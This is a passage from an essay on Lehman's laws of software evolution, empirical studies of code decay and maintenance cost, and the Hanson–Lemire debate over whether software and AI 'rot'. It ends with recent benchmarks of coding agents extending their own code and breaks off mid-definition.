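| Cyclomatic complexity, divided by possible pairs of modules | 3 of 9 |
| Average number of calls per function | 2 of 9 |
| Common coupling, divided by possible pairs of modules | 1 of 9 |

They concluded that law II was not confirmed for all the programs. The last row is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because the division makes a fall very likely. In the earlier case where each part interacts with five others, going from 100 to 200 parts cuts the share of possible pairs that are connected from 5.1% to 2.5%, even though each part still has five connections.

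The effect is extreme in Samba, which had 2 modules in the first release studied and 479 in the last. The number of possible pairs of modules therefore rose from 1 to 114,481. Even if total coupling had grown ten-thousandfold, coupling divided by the number of possible pairs would still have fallen.

The average number of calls per function is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the number of possible pairs. It fell significantly in five programs, rose in two, and had no clear trend in the other two. This suggests that functions do not inevitably become more dependent on each other as a program ages. But many new functions with few calls could also bring the average down.

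Similar studies have had mixed results. According to Neamtiu and colleagues, Wu and Holt looked for increasing complexity using measures such as calls per function and common coupling. They found signs of it over 85 versions of the database system PostgreSQL, but their results for 368 versions of Linux were inconclusive.

Some complexity may also lie outside the code that researchers measure. Godfrey and German argue that developers of modern systems spend much of their effort choosing and configuring outside components and services, which traditional measures miss. There is a hint of this in Linux, where Israeli and Feitelson found that the kernel gained system calls, the operations it offers to other programs, more slowly after 2003, while the number of configuration options kept growing at an increasing rate. A program with simple functions can still be hard to change if it has to work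 in thousands of configurations.

### What would refute law II?

Defenders of law II can attribute any fall in complexity to upkeep. Israeli and Feitelson wrote that the law is very hard to prove or disprove because it "allows both trends", rising and falling complexity.

The law is falsifiable in principle. It would be false if people kept changing a program without working to control its complexity, and the complexity still didn't rise. To observe this, a researcher has to measure that work separately from the complexity. Otherwise, the only evidence that anyone did the work is that complexity didn't rise, which is what the work was supposed to explain.

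The studies of OS/360, FW, Linux and the nine C programs did not do this. Israeli and Feitelson, citing Lawrence, thought it couldn't realistically be done, because programmers who extend a system usually also do some work to keep it maintainable. A programmer who adds student discounts to the museum's program might move all the discounts into one table at the same time. It would be hard to say how many of the hours spent on that change were anti-regressive.

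In an earlier study of how developers control complexity, Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers rarely took steps meant to reduce it. When complexity fell between releases, this was usually a by-product of redesigning or rebuilding a large part of the program. For example, the developers of BIND, a program that translates internet names into addresses, completely rewrote two components, and the program shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 between two releases.

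If programmers seldom do anti-regressive work and the average number of calls per function falls anyway, law II looks false for that measure. A defender could reasonably reply that the average is the wrong measure, for the reasons given above. A defender could also argue that writing new code in small, tidy functions takes extra effort and should count as anti-regressive work. That stretches Lehman's definition, since anti-regressive work was supposed to add no new functionality. It would also make the law very hard to test, because almost every program has had some careful programming.

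A better test would fix the measure in advance and measure difficulty directly. Researchers could take versions of a program from several points in its life and ask programmers of similar skill to make the same change to each. They could compare programs whose teams had recorded a lot of upkeep with programs whose teams had recorded very little. Law II predicts that the change would take longer in later versions of the neglected programs, so a different result would be evidence against the law. This test is expensive with human programmers, and anyone who repeats a change will remember the first attempt. It would be easier with AI agents that start each attempt with no memory of the last.

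I would treat law II as a plausible tendency, because the evidence doesn't support a much stronger verdict. The law is almost trivially true of total complexity, but it hasn't been shown that a typical change gets harder.

For a self-modifying AI, the most important number is k, the upkeep that each unit of progress requires in Belady and Lehman's budget. Even a successful test of law II would show only that k is greater than zero. For a team that does all its upkeep, the burden rises only if k rises as the program grows, and these studies did not estimate k at any program size.

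### The other laws

Laws I and VI, on continuing change and continuing growth, have the most support. Neamtiu and colleagues confirmed both for all nine programs they studied, and they cite a review by Fernández-Ramil and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about open-source software in general. But the tests were not demanding. For law I, a program passed if the number of changes was reliably above zero, and the researchers had chosen only actively maintained programs. Counting changes also doesn't test law I's claim that users become less satisfied with a program that nobody adapts.

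Linux provides somewhat better evidence for law I, because much of its new code supports new processors and devices. This is a fairly literal case of software adapting to a changing world, and an AI agent's harness would face the same pressure.

The evidence for laws III and V is weaker. According to law III, the process of change regulates itself. Neamtiu and colleagues tested this by checking whether programs sometimes shrank between releases, and eight of the nine did, whether measured in modules or functions. But programs can shrink for many reasons, such as the deletion of debugging code, so this is weak evidence of self-regulation. Lehman and colleagues marked law III as uncertain for FW because they had not identified a mechanism regulating its growth.

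Law V is hard to state precisely because Lehman kept changing it. In 1978 he proposed a safe limit on growth per release, and in 1980 he wrote that the content of successive releases stayed statistically constant. By 1997 the FW data had led Lehman and colleagues to question whether growth per release was constant. Neamtiu and colleagues found neither constant nor declining growth in any of their nine programs. Herraiz and colleagues suggest that the 1978 version reflected a time when companies shipped software by mail and courier, which made frequent releases expensive.

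Law IV, which says that the average rate of work stays about constant, matters more for the AI question. If it held for an AI, rising upkeep would leave less effort for new capability. OS/360's rate of eleven modules a day fits the law. For FW, Lehman and colleagues inferred a constant rate from how well Turski's curve fit, but said they still needed to measure the work itself.

Law IV failed for all nine open-source programs. One of the three tests was too strict, since it compared each program's daily changes with a constant series, while Lehman claimed only that the average was constant. The other two checked for a decline in the rate at which programmers changed or added functions, relative to program size, and found none. Neamtiu and colleagues were not surprised, because the number of developers on an open-source project tends to grow. Godfrey and German also think that newer studies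 cast doubt on laws III, IV and V.

So law IV may describe a company with a fixed budget, but it isn't a general fact about software. Like Lehman, Neamtiu and colleagues measured the total rate of work on each project. A rising maintenance burden could reduce how much new functionality each developer adds, but a growing team would hide that fall in the project's total.

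## Does software quality decline, and what does upkeep cost?

A project's total rate of work can hold steady while each change gets more expensive, so researchers have to look for the maintenance burden in records of quality and cost. Those records show that complex code costs more to change and that one very large system became somewhat harder to change as it aged, but they don't show a burden that rises without limit.

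### Three meanings of "declining quality"

Under Law VII, a program's quality will appear to decline unless its developers rigorously adapt it. This could mean that the code gets worse because changes introduce faults or slow the program down. It could mean that the program's circumstances change, as they did for the payroll program when the tax rules changed. Or it could mean that users come to expect more. For example, museum visitors who were once happy to buy tickets at the door may be annoyed that they can't buy them on a phone.

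Lehman's explanation moved between these meanings. In 1996 he attributed the decline to outdated assumptions and rising expectations. In 2001 Lehman and Ramil mentioned those causes too, but concluded that the underlying cause "appears to relate to a growth in complexity". They also pointed out that users judge quality by reliability and speed, while a chief executive judges it by what the program contributes to profits. A program can therefore get worse for one and better for the other.

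Each meaning needs its own evidence. A researcher could test whether the code gets worse by giving old and new versions the same tasks and counting the failures. The researcher could test the effect of changing surroundings by leaving one version unchanged and tracking how often it fails over time. If expectations are rising, users would become less satisfied with a program even though it still does its original job as well as before.

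Bug reports alone can't distinguish the three, and they also increase when a program gains users. This may be partly why Lehman's industrial data neither confirmed nor refuted law VII. Neamtiu and colleagues, whose data included bug counts for each release, listed it as one of six laws that either failed for some of their nine programs or whose validity depended on how one defined the terms.

Self-modification itself would add to an AI's maintenance work only by making its code worse. A changing world and more demanding users would create work even for an AI that never modified its own code, and the amount would depend on how fast the world and users' demands changed.

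### Code decay in a telephone switch

The best-known study of worsening code is *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1999), which used the complete change records of a fifteen-year-old telephone switching system that more than 10,000 developers had worked on. Two of the five researchers worked at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to the system's manufacturer. *Does Code Decay?* defines code as "decayed" if it is harder to change than it should be, judging by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. A program can decay in this sense while becoming more valuable, because the same changes may cause both.

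Their analysis covered one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, which developers had edited some 130,000 times. The company divided work on it into small "modification requests", and the share that touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Eick and colleagues treated this as a clear symptom of decay, since a change to well-organised code should stay in one place.

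The share of multi-file requests more than doubled, but almost 19 requests in 20 still touched a single file. If a multi-file request costs three times as much as a single-file one, the average cost of a request rises by about 6% over the seven years. If it costs ten times as much, the average rises by about 23%. Both multiples are invented for illustration.

Some of the increase may have causes other than decay. Eick and colleagues acknowledged that the subsystem's growth could explain part of it. One of the organisations working on the system also stopped assigning developers to particular modules and instead assigned them to features, which they worked on across modules. A developer who works that way might well touch more files per request, even if the code is no harder to change.

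The researchers also drew maps of the subsystem, placing modules close together if developers had often changed them together. The 1988 map had two separate clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, relative to how spread out each one was, fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989, and then only to 3.6 by 1996. So most of this loss of modularity happened in a single year. However, each map used all the changes made up to its date, so the later maps would have been slow to show any further deterioration.

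### Faults and effort

Decay should also affect the number of faults. A companion study, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), found that a module's history of changes was generally a better guide to its faults than measurements of its code. The best model gave each module a score:

fault potential = sum over past changes of e^(−0.75 × age of change in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

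Large, recent changes count most in the model, and a change loses half its weight about every eleven months. Once the model included the size and date of each change, adding the module's size, its complexity, or the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions.

This model predicts that faults level off when the pace of change is steady, because old changes stop causing faults about as fast as new ones start. If programmers make 100 changes of equal size to a module every year, and a brand-new change has a weight of 1, the total weight is about 70 after one year and 127 after four, and it never exceeds 133.

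That is weaker than evidence of an actual levelling off. The researchers fitted the model to differences between modules over a single two-year period. The same change might cause more faults in a twenty-year-old program than in a five-year-old one, and the model would not show it.

Eick and colleagues had much less data on effort, because the company recorded hours only for whole features, such as call waiting. They fitted a model to 54 features and called the results suggestive. The model explained 38% of the variation in effort (measured on a logarithmic scale). Other things being equal, changing two files instead of one adds about 10% to the predicted effort, while changing 100 instead of 50 more than doubles it. The model also predicts less effort for features with more edits, which puzzled the researchers, who traced it to about five unusual cases.

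Overall, they concluded that the code had decayed but that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". This didn't surprise them, since the system was a successful product still gaining features.

### What complex code costs

*Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs* (Banker, Datar and colleagues, 1990) analysed 65 maintenance projects on 17 of Mellon Bank's software systems. The average project took about a thousand hours. The paper estimated how much complexity, measured in three ways, added to the hours, after controlling for each project's size, its programmers' skill and experience, and several other factors.

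In their terms, a module is a separately compiled file and a procedure is a smaller unit inside it. A distant jump is an instruction that sends the program to a different part of the module, so a reader has to keep both places in mind.

| Measure | Effect on a project of average size | Extra cost if a system is one standard deviation worse than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average module size | 0.6 hours less for each additional statement | 10% |
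| Average procedure size | 15 hours more for each statement above or below 45 | about 30% |
| Share of statements that are distant jumps | 140 hours more for each percentage point | 15% |

Average procedure size ranged from 13 statements in one system to 115 in another. Taken literally, the estimate of 15 hours per statement means that procedures of 115 statements add about 1,050 hours, as much as a whole average project. Projects also took less work when modules were larger. The researchers had expected this might happen, because a change to a system of very small modules spreads across many of them. Dividing a program too finely can therefore make it harder to change.

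Banker and colleagues concluded that high complexity accounted for about 30% of the bank's maintenance costs and 20% of its total software costs over the life of a system. These figures come from comparing different systems in the same few years. Some of the systems dated from the mid-1970s and had a reputation for poor design, so part of their complexity may have been there from the start. The study is good evidence that complexity is expensive, but it has little bearing on whether complexity, or its cost, grows with age.

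Earlier field studies had found much weaker effects. Banker and colleagues describe one by Vessey and Weber on business programs in Australia and the United States. More modular code needed fewer repairs in one of their datasets, and modularity made no difference in the other. Eick and colleagues report that complexity, modularity and frequency of modification together explained only 12% of the variation in repair rates. Vessey and Weber also reviewed research on structured programming, a disciplined style that avoids arbitrary jumps, and found about as many studies with no significant effect as with a benefit. They thought this was partly because researchers had not controlled for other influences. That is plausible, since a big project on a simple system can easily take longer than a small one on a complex system.

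A more recent study by Benaroch and Lyytinen covers over 400 systems at a large financial institution, with maintenance teams in 30 countries. According to Whitman School of Management's *How Should Companies Best Staff the Teams That Perform Software Maintenance* (2023), they assumed that productivity falls exponentially with complexity, so that beyond some level a small increase in complexity does great harm. They found that changes in a team's membership were harmful when complexity was very high. This fits Belady and Lehman's exponential equation, in which losing familiarity does the most harm when a program is complex. But Benaroch and Lyytinen chose the exponential curve based on past research, so their results are not independent evidence that the curve is right.

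### Maintenance's share of spending

People often cite the large share of software spending that goes to maintenance as proof that software decays. Lehman wrote in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance and 30% to development. Stark's *Measurements to Manage Software Maintenance* (1997) gives a range of 60% to 80%, and Neamtiu and colleagues in 2011 cited estimates from 50% to 90% of total costs.

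Some of the figures in circulation for the maintenance share have no clear origin. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* repeats 60 to 80 percent and credits it only to "industry data". CAST, which sells software analysis tools, gives 75 percent in *Software Maintainability* without naming a source. The numbers have stayed steady since 1977, perhaps because the true share has barely moved, or because people have kept repeating old estimates. None of the later figures is clearly better than Lehman's.

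The share would be a poor measure of decay even if it were accurate. Suppose a program costs 100 units to build and exactly 20 units a year to maintain. Maintenance makes up 50% of its total cost after five years, 67% after ten and 80% after twenty. Nothing has got harder. The program has simply lasted longer. (Lehman's 70% is a different kind of number, a whole country's spending in one year, and it depends on how many new programs people were writing.)

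Lehman also counted new features as maintenance, so most of what he called maintenance isn't upkeep. In the late 1970s, Lientz and Swanson surveyed what maintenance staff did. According to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, their pilot study of 69 organisations found that an average of 60% of maintenance work went on enhancements, better documentation and more efficient code. The organisations' biggest problems concerned management, such as coping with customers' growing demands for new features.

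Lientz and Swanson called this 60% "perfective maintenance". Eick and colleagues use the same term for almost the opposite, work that makes a program easier to maintain without adding functions or fixing faults. Someone who combined figures from the two studies could easily count new features as upkeep.

Combining Lehman's figure with Lientz and Swanson's gives a rough estimate of the maintenance burden. If 70% of spending is maintenance and 60% of that is perfective in Lientz and Swanson's sense, then perfective work is 42% of all spending and the rest of maintenance is 28%. The burden would be somewhat above 28%, because their perfective category includes documentation, which belongs with upkeep. The two figures come from different samples and describe only the late 1970s, but they suggest a burden much closer to a third of spending than to 70%.

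### Does refactoring pay for itself?

Banker and colleagues estimated that correctable complexity cost the bank several million dollars a year, and suggested that the potential savings could justify buying tools that restructure code automatically. Their listed funders were the National Science Foundation and university research centres, so they had no obvious interest in selling such tools.

The estimate assumes that a messy program, once tidied, costs as little to maintain as one that was always tidy. That could easily be wrong, because a tool can remove the distant jumps without restoring a design that nobody understands any more. Programmers who knew the old layout also have to learn the new one. In Belady and Lehman's equation, refactoring therefore lowers both complexity and familiarity, and the saving comes only after familiarity recovers.

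Refactoring may also introduce faults. In the fault model for the telephone switch, a large restructuring counts as a large recent change, so it raises the number of faults expected over the next year or two. The model doesn't distinguish refactoring from other changes, and careful refactoring may be much safer than the average change. But a team that measured its fault rate six months after a clean-up might find that it hadn't improved, or had got worse, even if the clean-up was worthwhile in the long run.

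Eick and colleagues reported only "suggestive indications" that work on maintainability slows decay, and they were still investigating whether it was worth the cost. *Software Development Practices, Software Complexity, and Software Maintenance Performance* notes more generally that the consequences of good or bad practices are hard to assess because they emerge over a program's whole life.

A simple before-and-after comparison would not solve this. Teams tend to refactor the modules that are giving them most trouble, and a module in an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anybody refactors it. A convincing study would choose at random which troublesome modules to refactor, leave the others alone, and compare the cost of later changes over several years. None of the studies described here did that. The case for refactoring therefore rests mostly on the cost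 of complexity, which is well supported, and on the assumption that refactoring removes that cost, which has much less behind it. (Whether AI agents refactor well is a separate matter.)

### Does the burden keep rising?

If each unit of progress requires k units of upkeep, as in Belady and Lehman's budget, a team that does all its upkeep spends k/(1 + k) of its effort on maintenance. This burden reaches 50% when k is 1, and 90% only when k is 9. If k is constant, the burden stays fixed, but if k keeps growing, progress would eventually almost stop.

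The telephone switch fits the flat-tax case better. Changes to it spread across more of the code over time, but the increase was slow, and after fifteen years its developers were still adding features. That would be surprising if k had been growing quickly throughout, although a growing workforce could have hidden some of the increase.

Lehman and Ramil quote the software economist Barry Boehm, who wrote in 1981 that in most cases maintenance "will settle into a fairly predictable equilibrium". Boehm was describing the total effort that an organisation puts into maintenance, and he attributed the equilibrium to social, economic and political inertia. Stable total effort does not imply a constant burden, because an organisation can keep its maintenance staff at fifty people for a decade while they spend more and more of their time on repairs and less on enhancements.

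Lehman and Ramil were more pessimistic. They thought the systems they studied grew more slowly with age most likely because of growing complexity. They doubted that falling demand explained the slowdown, because developers said that more work was always waiting than in progress. They expected the decline to be inevitable unless companies improved their methods. But, as with FW, they inferred the role of complexity from the slowdown.

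Estimating k directly would require many years of data on how much of the effort spent on each change went to progress and how much to upkeep. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) describes an algorithm that does part of this task by using a project's change records to identify what has made changes harder. A method like this could compare similar changes from different years to test whether age itself increases the effort they take.

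The evidence suggests that well-kept systems carry a substantial maintenance burden that rises slowly, if at all. Badly kept systems, like the ones Parnas described, can do much worse, and Eick and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of systems that nobody could change any further. Such systems rarely last long enough to supply fifteen years of data, so long-term studies probably underestimate the burden for software in general. A self-modifying AI would face the lighter burden only if it did its upkeep as well as the teams whose systems survived.

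## Who has extended the argument to minds and AI?

Lehman's laws are about programs, and the studies so far all concern programs that people maintained. The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years writing AI software before he became a professor, thinks software ages for a reason that applies to most systems that adapt, including minds. He expects AI to age too. In 2015 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued that Hanson was wrong about both software and AI.

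### Hanson's idea of rot

Hanson restated his hypothesis in *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that systems that adapt to their contexts tend to become "more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts", which he calls rot. He claims to see it in human and animal brains, software, product designs, species and individual cells. In a later post he added firms, empires and legal systems.

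Law II exempts programs whose maintainers do enough upkeep, but rot is harder to avoid. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a written summary of Hanson's 2025 podcast interview, says that a team can reduce technical debt, whereas rot builds up even in clean code. Hanson's own post is less absolute. He wrote that nobody knows how to prevent rot at a reasonable cost, and that the exceptions are mostly systems that are small and simple, have stable surroundings, or receive "crazy amounts of redesign effort". In Belady and Lehman's terms, his claim is that k is so high that replacing the program is usually cheaper.

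Robin Hanson explained the mechanism to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Rot*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. When a system's surroundings change, its maintainers usually have to change several parts in matching ways, then keep them matching from then on. For example, if a museum starts accepting foreign currency, its ticket and refund functions have to use the same exchange rate.

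Callard asked why programmers don't make such changes without relying on the match. (The museum could keep the exchange rate in one place that both functions read.) Hanson said he had no good answer, but that people who write a lot of software can see that it happens. This leaves a serious gap in the argument when it is applied to AI. A better programmer would create fewer of these connections if they result from haste or not knowing the design, but even a superhuman programmer would accumulate them if they are unavoidable.

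Hanson also told Callard that when a refactored program starts to rot, a team can refactor it again, but that this works less well than before. He gave no data for this claim. If it is true, k would rise as a program ages, which the long-term studies did not measure.

Some systems don't rot. Hanson's software example is a library of matrix operations, which still works after decades because the definition of a matrix doesn't change. Lehman would have called most of it S-type. Hanson's biological example is species that can live in many environments. A beetle species that adapts to the desert will find it harder to adapt to the jungle than its unspecialised ancestor would have. But if every species became less adaptable in this way, life would have lost its ability to adapt long ago. Hanson guesses that no easy way to prevent rot ever evolved, and that the surviving lineages have continually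 devoted substantial resources to preventing it. If so, a system can carry a heavy maintenance burden for a very long time without the burden growing.

### Architecture and content

Hanson divides a system into content, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. He acknowledges that this is a spectrum.

Suppose the museum's program assumes that every ticket admits one person on one day. A new exhibition is content, because adding it only takes a new line in a table. An annual pass breaks the assumption, so a programmer has to change every function that relies on it, such as those for refunds and the daily visitor count. If there are ten such functions and each takes four hours, adding the annual pass takes 40 hours. If the museum waits ten years, by which time a hundred functions rely on the assumption, the same change takes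 400 hours, while a new exhibition still takes a few minutes to add.

As the example suggests, a program can become more useful while its architecture becomes harder to change. Hanson discusses a real case, the programming language FORTRAN, in *Can Humans Be The FORTRAN Of Creatures?* on Overcoming Bias. IBM developed FORTRAN in the 1950s, and scientists still use it. Hanson thinks better languages are possible, but FORTRAN came first and people built a great deal around it. Its early features are still recognisable in current versions.

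Hanson claims that architecture gets harder to change as more content comes to depend on it. This goes beyond the definition of content as the part that is easy to change, which implies only that architecture is hard to change.

### Emulated minds that grow old

Hanson applied this idea to minds in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a computer emulation of a human brain, built from a detailed scan. In his scenario, ems are cheaper than human workers and take over nearly all jobs. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human and that the em economy would double roughly every month. An em would therefore experience about a century in one doubling, after which it would have to retire because its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers. In the later blog post, he puts an em's working life at "a few subjective centuries".

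An em (an emulated human brain) has no cells to wear out, so if it ages, the cause has to be how it learns. Hanson suggested to Callard that human brains become inflexible because learning creates more and more interconnections. But human brains also age physically. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed to dying neurons and the build-up of plaques, and asked whether any research showed cognitive decline that these could not explain. People learn more as their brain tissue ages, so ordinary human aging can't easily show which of the two causes the inflexibility. Most of Hanson's other examples also have rival explanations, so his long list supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Old firms, for instance, may grow slowly because their markets are full.

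Rafal Smigrodzki argued on a mailing list that an em could refactor its own mind, since brains are highly modular and an em could keep its important memories while discarding the rest. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software. He compared redesigning a brain to working out the principles of old financial programs from their machine instructions, without the source code. In *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that people who want software to do something new mostly write a new tool, while evolution had to keep reworking the tools already in the brain, which left them badly entangled.

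By Hanson's own account, then, an em is a poor model for an AI's harness, which is written software. An em may be a better model for the AI's weights, although one commenter replied that neural networks don't rot.

Even if every em ages, the em economy can keep growing very fast, because employers replace old ems with copies of fresh scans of young humans. Suppose (with invented figures) that a fresh em needs 20 subjective years of training and then works for 80. Training replacements then takes a fifth of ems' time, and that share stays the same however many generations retire.

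### Lemire's defence of old software

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Lemire accepted that software becomes less useful if nobody updates it, but he rejected the idea that the updates themselves do damage. If they did, an AI might have to limit how much it learned in order to live a long time.

Lemire's main counterexamples were Apache and Linux. He called Apache the most important web server software. Its name is a play on "a patched server", because programmers had patched it so heavily. Torvalds originally wrote the Linux kernel to run Unix on PCs with a 386 processor, and by 2015 it ran much of the internet and was the basis of Android. Lemire thought it had become thousands of times more flexible.

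He also argued more generally that start-ups build on existing databases and web servers without rewriting them first. If old software grew inflexible with each update, they would have to rewrite it, and starting a company would cost millions of dollars. The software industry relies on old code more than it did in the 1970s, when people wrote nearly everything from scratch, and it is still growing quickly.

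Lemire attributed this success partly to modularity, such as the separation between Linux's drivers. The kernel had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, far more code than one person could remember. He expected an AI to benefit in the same way and to get better at most things as it aged.

Programmers often start again from scratch, and Lemire thought they overrate doing so because writing code is more fun than reading it and just as hard. He noted that new programming languages are usually slower and less flexible at first than old ones. He also thought that technical debt affects new software as much as old, and that years of use in different settings tend to expose it.

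Lemire challenged Hanson to find a way to measure "software age". If updates do damage, heavily developed programs such as Linux should age faster than programs that people rarely change, but Lemire believed the opposite. His comparison would be hard to interpret because he also thought that the best projects attract the most updates. A program that started out flexible would get more updates and still be more flexible years later, even if each update did some damage.

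Part of the disagreement is over the word "flexible". In the comments on Lemire's post, a reader, Alex, wrote that Linux runs on far more machines than before but has become harder to change. Alex said programmers could easily change an interface in Linux's early days, but a change now affects hundreds of device drivers and thousands of programmers who expect the old behaviour. Lemire answered that his students could write new modules with relatively little experience, and that supporting old interfaces is a choice. Both may well be right, since a new module is content and a widely used interface is architecture. Hanson's hypothesis is about how hard a system is to change, so a growing range of uses doesn't refute it.

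Another reader, Andre Vellino, supported Hanson with the example of Nortel's telephone switching software, which grew more brittle as it got bigger. Programmers often copied a colleague's feature and modified only the parts they understood, which spread hidden bugs. Nortel refactored a lot, which one director compared to changing a truck's wheels while it was moving. But Vellino expected that really smart software, capable of building new software, would avoid or solve the problem.

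Lemire later conceded more about AI than about software. In *The courage to face what we do not understand* (2015), he wrote that an AI could suffer from "cognitive rigidity". After years of training on one task, any small change might make it worse, so it would stop learning, and another program that started from new assumptions could overtake it. He thought this was avoidable, citing Intel's repeated adoption of new techniques, though one company's record is weak evidence for a claim about AI.

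### Can anyone spot a poor fit in advance?

Hanson replied about a year after Lemire's first post. He argued that Lemire's old systems had lasted because they never changed their core architecture. If an architecture suits a stable problem, people keep building on it, and starting a rival from scratch is too much trouble. If a new environment needs a different architecture, they mostly have to start again. Lemire had mentioned that some companies were replacing Oracle's database software, and Hanson took this as a sign that its architecture no longer fitted well enough. He also thought that people start again far too often for youthful arrogance to be the only reason. (Lemire hadn't said that it was. He also wrote that new programs compete with old ones by building on new ideas.)

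Hanson's answer could explain any outcome, since one can attribute an old system's survival to an architecture that suited the problem and its replacement to one that didn't. Law II has the same weakness when its defenders credit every fall in complexity to upkeep. Hanson's answer yields predictions only if someone can judge how well the architecture suits the problem before knowing whether the system lasts.

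A programmer can sometimes predict which changes will be hard by listing the assumptions that many parts of a program share and asking which likely demands would break them. The museum's programmer could predict, before anyone asked for either, that annual passes would take a lot of work to add and new exhibitions would take little. Oracle's engineers could have known before any customer left that they had not built its database to run on thousands of cloud servers.

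Linux shows how the method can fail. In the early 1990s, a critic could reasonably have counted the 386 processor as part of the kernel's architecture and predicted trouble on phones and supercomputers, where Linux now runs. The code for the processor may have been separate enough to count as content all along, or programmers may have changed the architecture, which would make Linux a real counterexample. Hanson's reply did not discuss the kernel's history, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The method also can't help with demands that nobody has thought of yet.

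An unnamed commenter on Hanson's reply made a useful distinction between an architecture that has lost flexibility through compromises for particular content and one that was never flexible enough. For example, the programming language C is awkward for writing code that works on any type of data because its designers didn't design it for that purpose, not because they spoiled it with bad patches. The commenter thought Oracle was a similar case, and expected every architecture to prove too inflexible in this way eventually if the world changes enough. The commenter thought decay through compromise was avoidable, but admitted that this was only intuition.

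The distinction leaves out the museum's problem, where nobody compromised the design and more functions simply came to rely on it. This is entrenchment, and it is closest to what Hanson means when he says that content makes an architecture harder to change. The experiment that would test law II, making the same change to old and recent versions of a program, could also separate these three cases. If an annual pass costs 40 hours in the museum's first version, the results might look like this:

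| What went wrong | Functions to change in year 10 | Hours per function | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The design never fitted | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| The design decayed | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| The design became entrenched | 100 | 4 | 400 |

A design that was a poor fit from the start would cause trouble for a self-modifying AI even if the AI never changed its code. Good upkeep could prevent decay. Entrenchment would affect even an AI that made every change carefully, because entrenchment comes from adding useful things to a design that works.

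### Would superintelligence make a difference?

Hanson doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. In the later blog post, he describes a popular vision of a superintelligence that improves itself indefinitely and preserves its values forever. He says he expects that people who hold this vision have not thought enough about rot.

In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that evolution gets stuck because it can only take small steps, each of which has to be an improvement, while an intelligent designer can see a better design and jump to it. In an unsigned reply, someone defending Hanson's position, possibly Hanson himself, accepted that intelligence makes such jumps easier but denied that it makes them easy. They wrote that entrenchment "will continue even with superintelligence", but gave little argument for this beyond the fact that systems under human management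 are entrenched too.

Another commenter replied that growth makes old work easy to redo, because the world will produce more in the next hundred years than in all of history so far. The same reasoning applies to a single program. Suppose rewriting it takes as much effort as writing it did. If a team puts in the same effort every year, redoing ten years of work takes ten years. If the total effort put into the program doubles every year, the team will put in seven times the original total over the next three years, and a rewrite will take a seventh of that effort.

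The response was that AI will not be so powerful in the near future, and that redesign has a coordination problem, because each small group does better by matching the existing standard even if everyone might gain from a new one. An AI with full control of its own code could avoid some of this problem, but it would still have to work with other people's tools, chips and data formats.

In *After Eating It, Software Will Bite The World*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself writes that a software company can afford to be sloppy while its market expands, because revenue from new customers will usually pay for a complete rewrite later. He expects rot to become a serious problem when the world's population and economy shrink, leaving fewer customers to pay for old software. So his view doesn't imply that a rapidly growing AI would slow down.

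### Other authors

Few people seem to have applied Lehman's laws to AI by name. Hanson's hypothesis resembles law II, but neither he nor Lemire mentions Lehman in their exchange. Hanson refers instead to academic work on how design features become entrenched. Paul Allen and Nathan Lambert describe a "complexity brake", a related argument about the pace of AI progress.

In a 2015 proposal, part of George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, Hanson planned to study AI using models of ordinary software. He assumed that human-level AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools. He would spend a year collecting models of what it costs to write, test and extend code and to adapt it to new environments, and then apply them to AI systems near the human level. The university's budget was about $265,000 over three years. Hanson wrote that he knew of nobody else inclined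 to do this work. AI agents could not do much maintenance on their own code in 2015, so the proposal had to rely on evidence from human programmers.

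## Does code degrade when AI agents keep extending it?

Coding agents can now extend and repair programs on their own, and in 2026 several research groups tested what happens when agents keep adding to the same program. The code usually gets messier, and the agents fail more often as they go on. It is less clear that the mess causes the failures.

Most earlier research could not show whether code degrades as AI agents keep extending it. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that studies tended to examine isolated tasks, such as repairing or summarising a piece of code. Such tests end before an agent's shortcuts can make its later work harder.

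### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems split into a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its earlier code.

In one problem the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches that recognise the structure of code, and the fifth adds three more languages. Like Parnas's designers, the agent has to guess which changes will come, and if it scatters assumptions about Python through its first version, it will have a lot to rewrite.

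The specifications describe only what the program should do when run, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests and has to infer some of the required behaviour from the specification. Each checkpoint is a new session, in which the agent has its earlier files but no record of earlier conversations.

The standard instruction was to implement the specification completely, with the added line "That is all you need to do." Because it didn't include upkeep, the benchmark is a fairly good test of law II, although an agent might still have tidied the code without being asked.

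### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of code quality. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f gets a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Then

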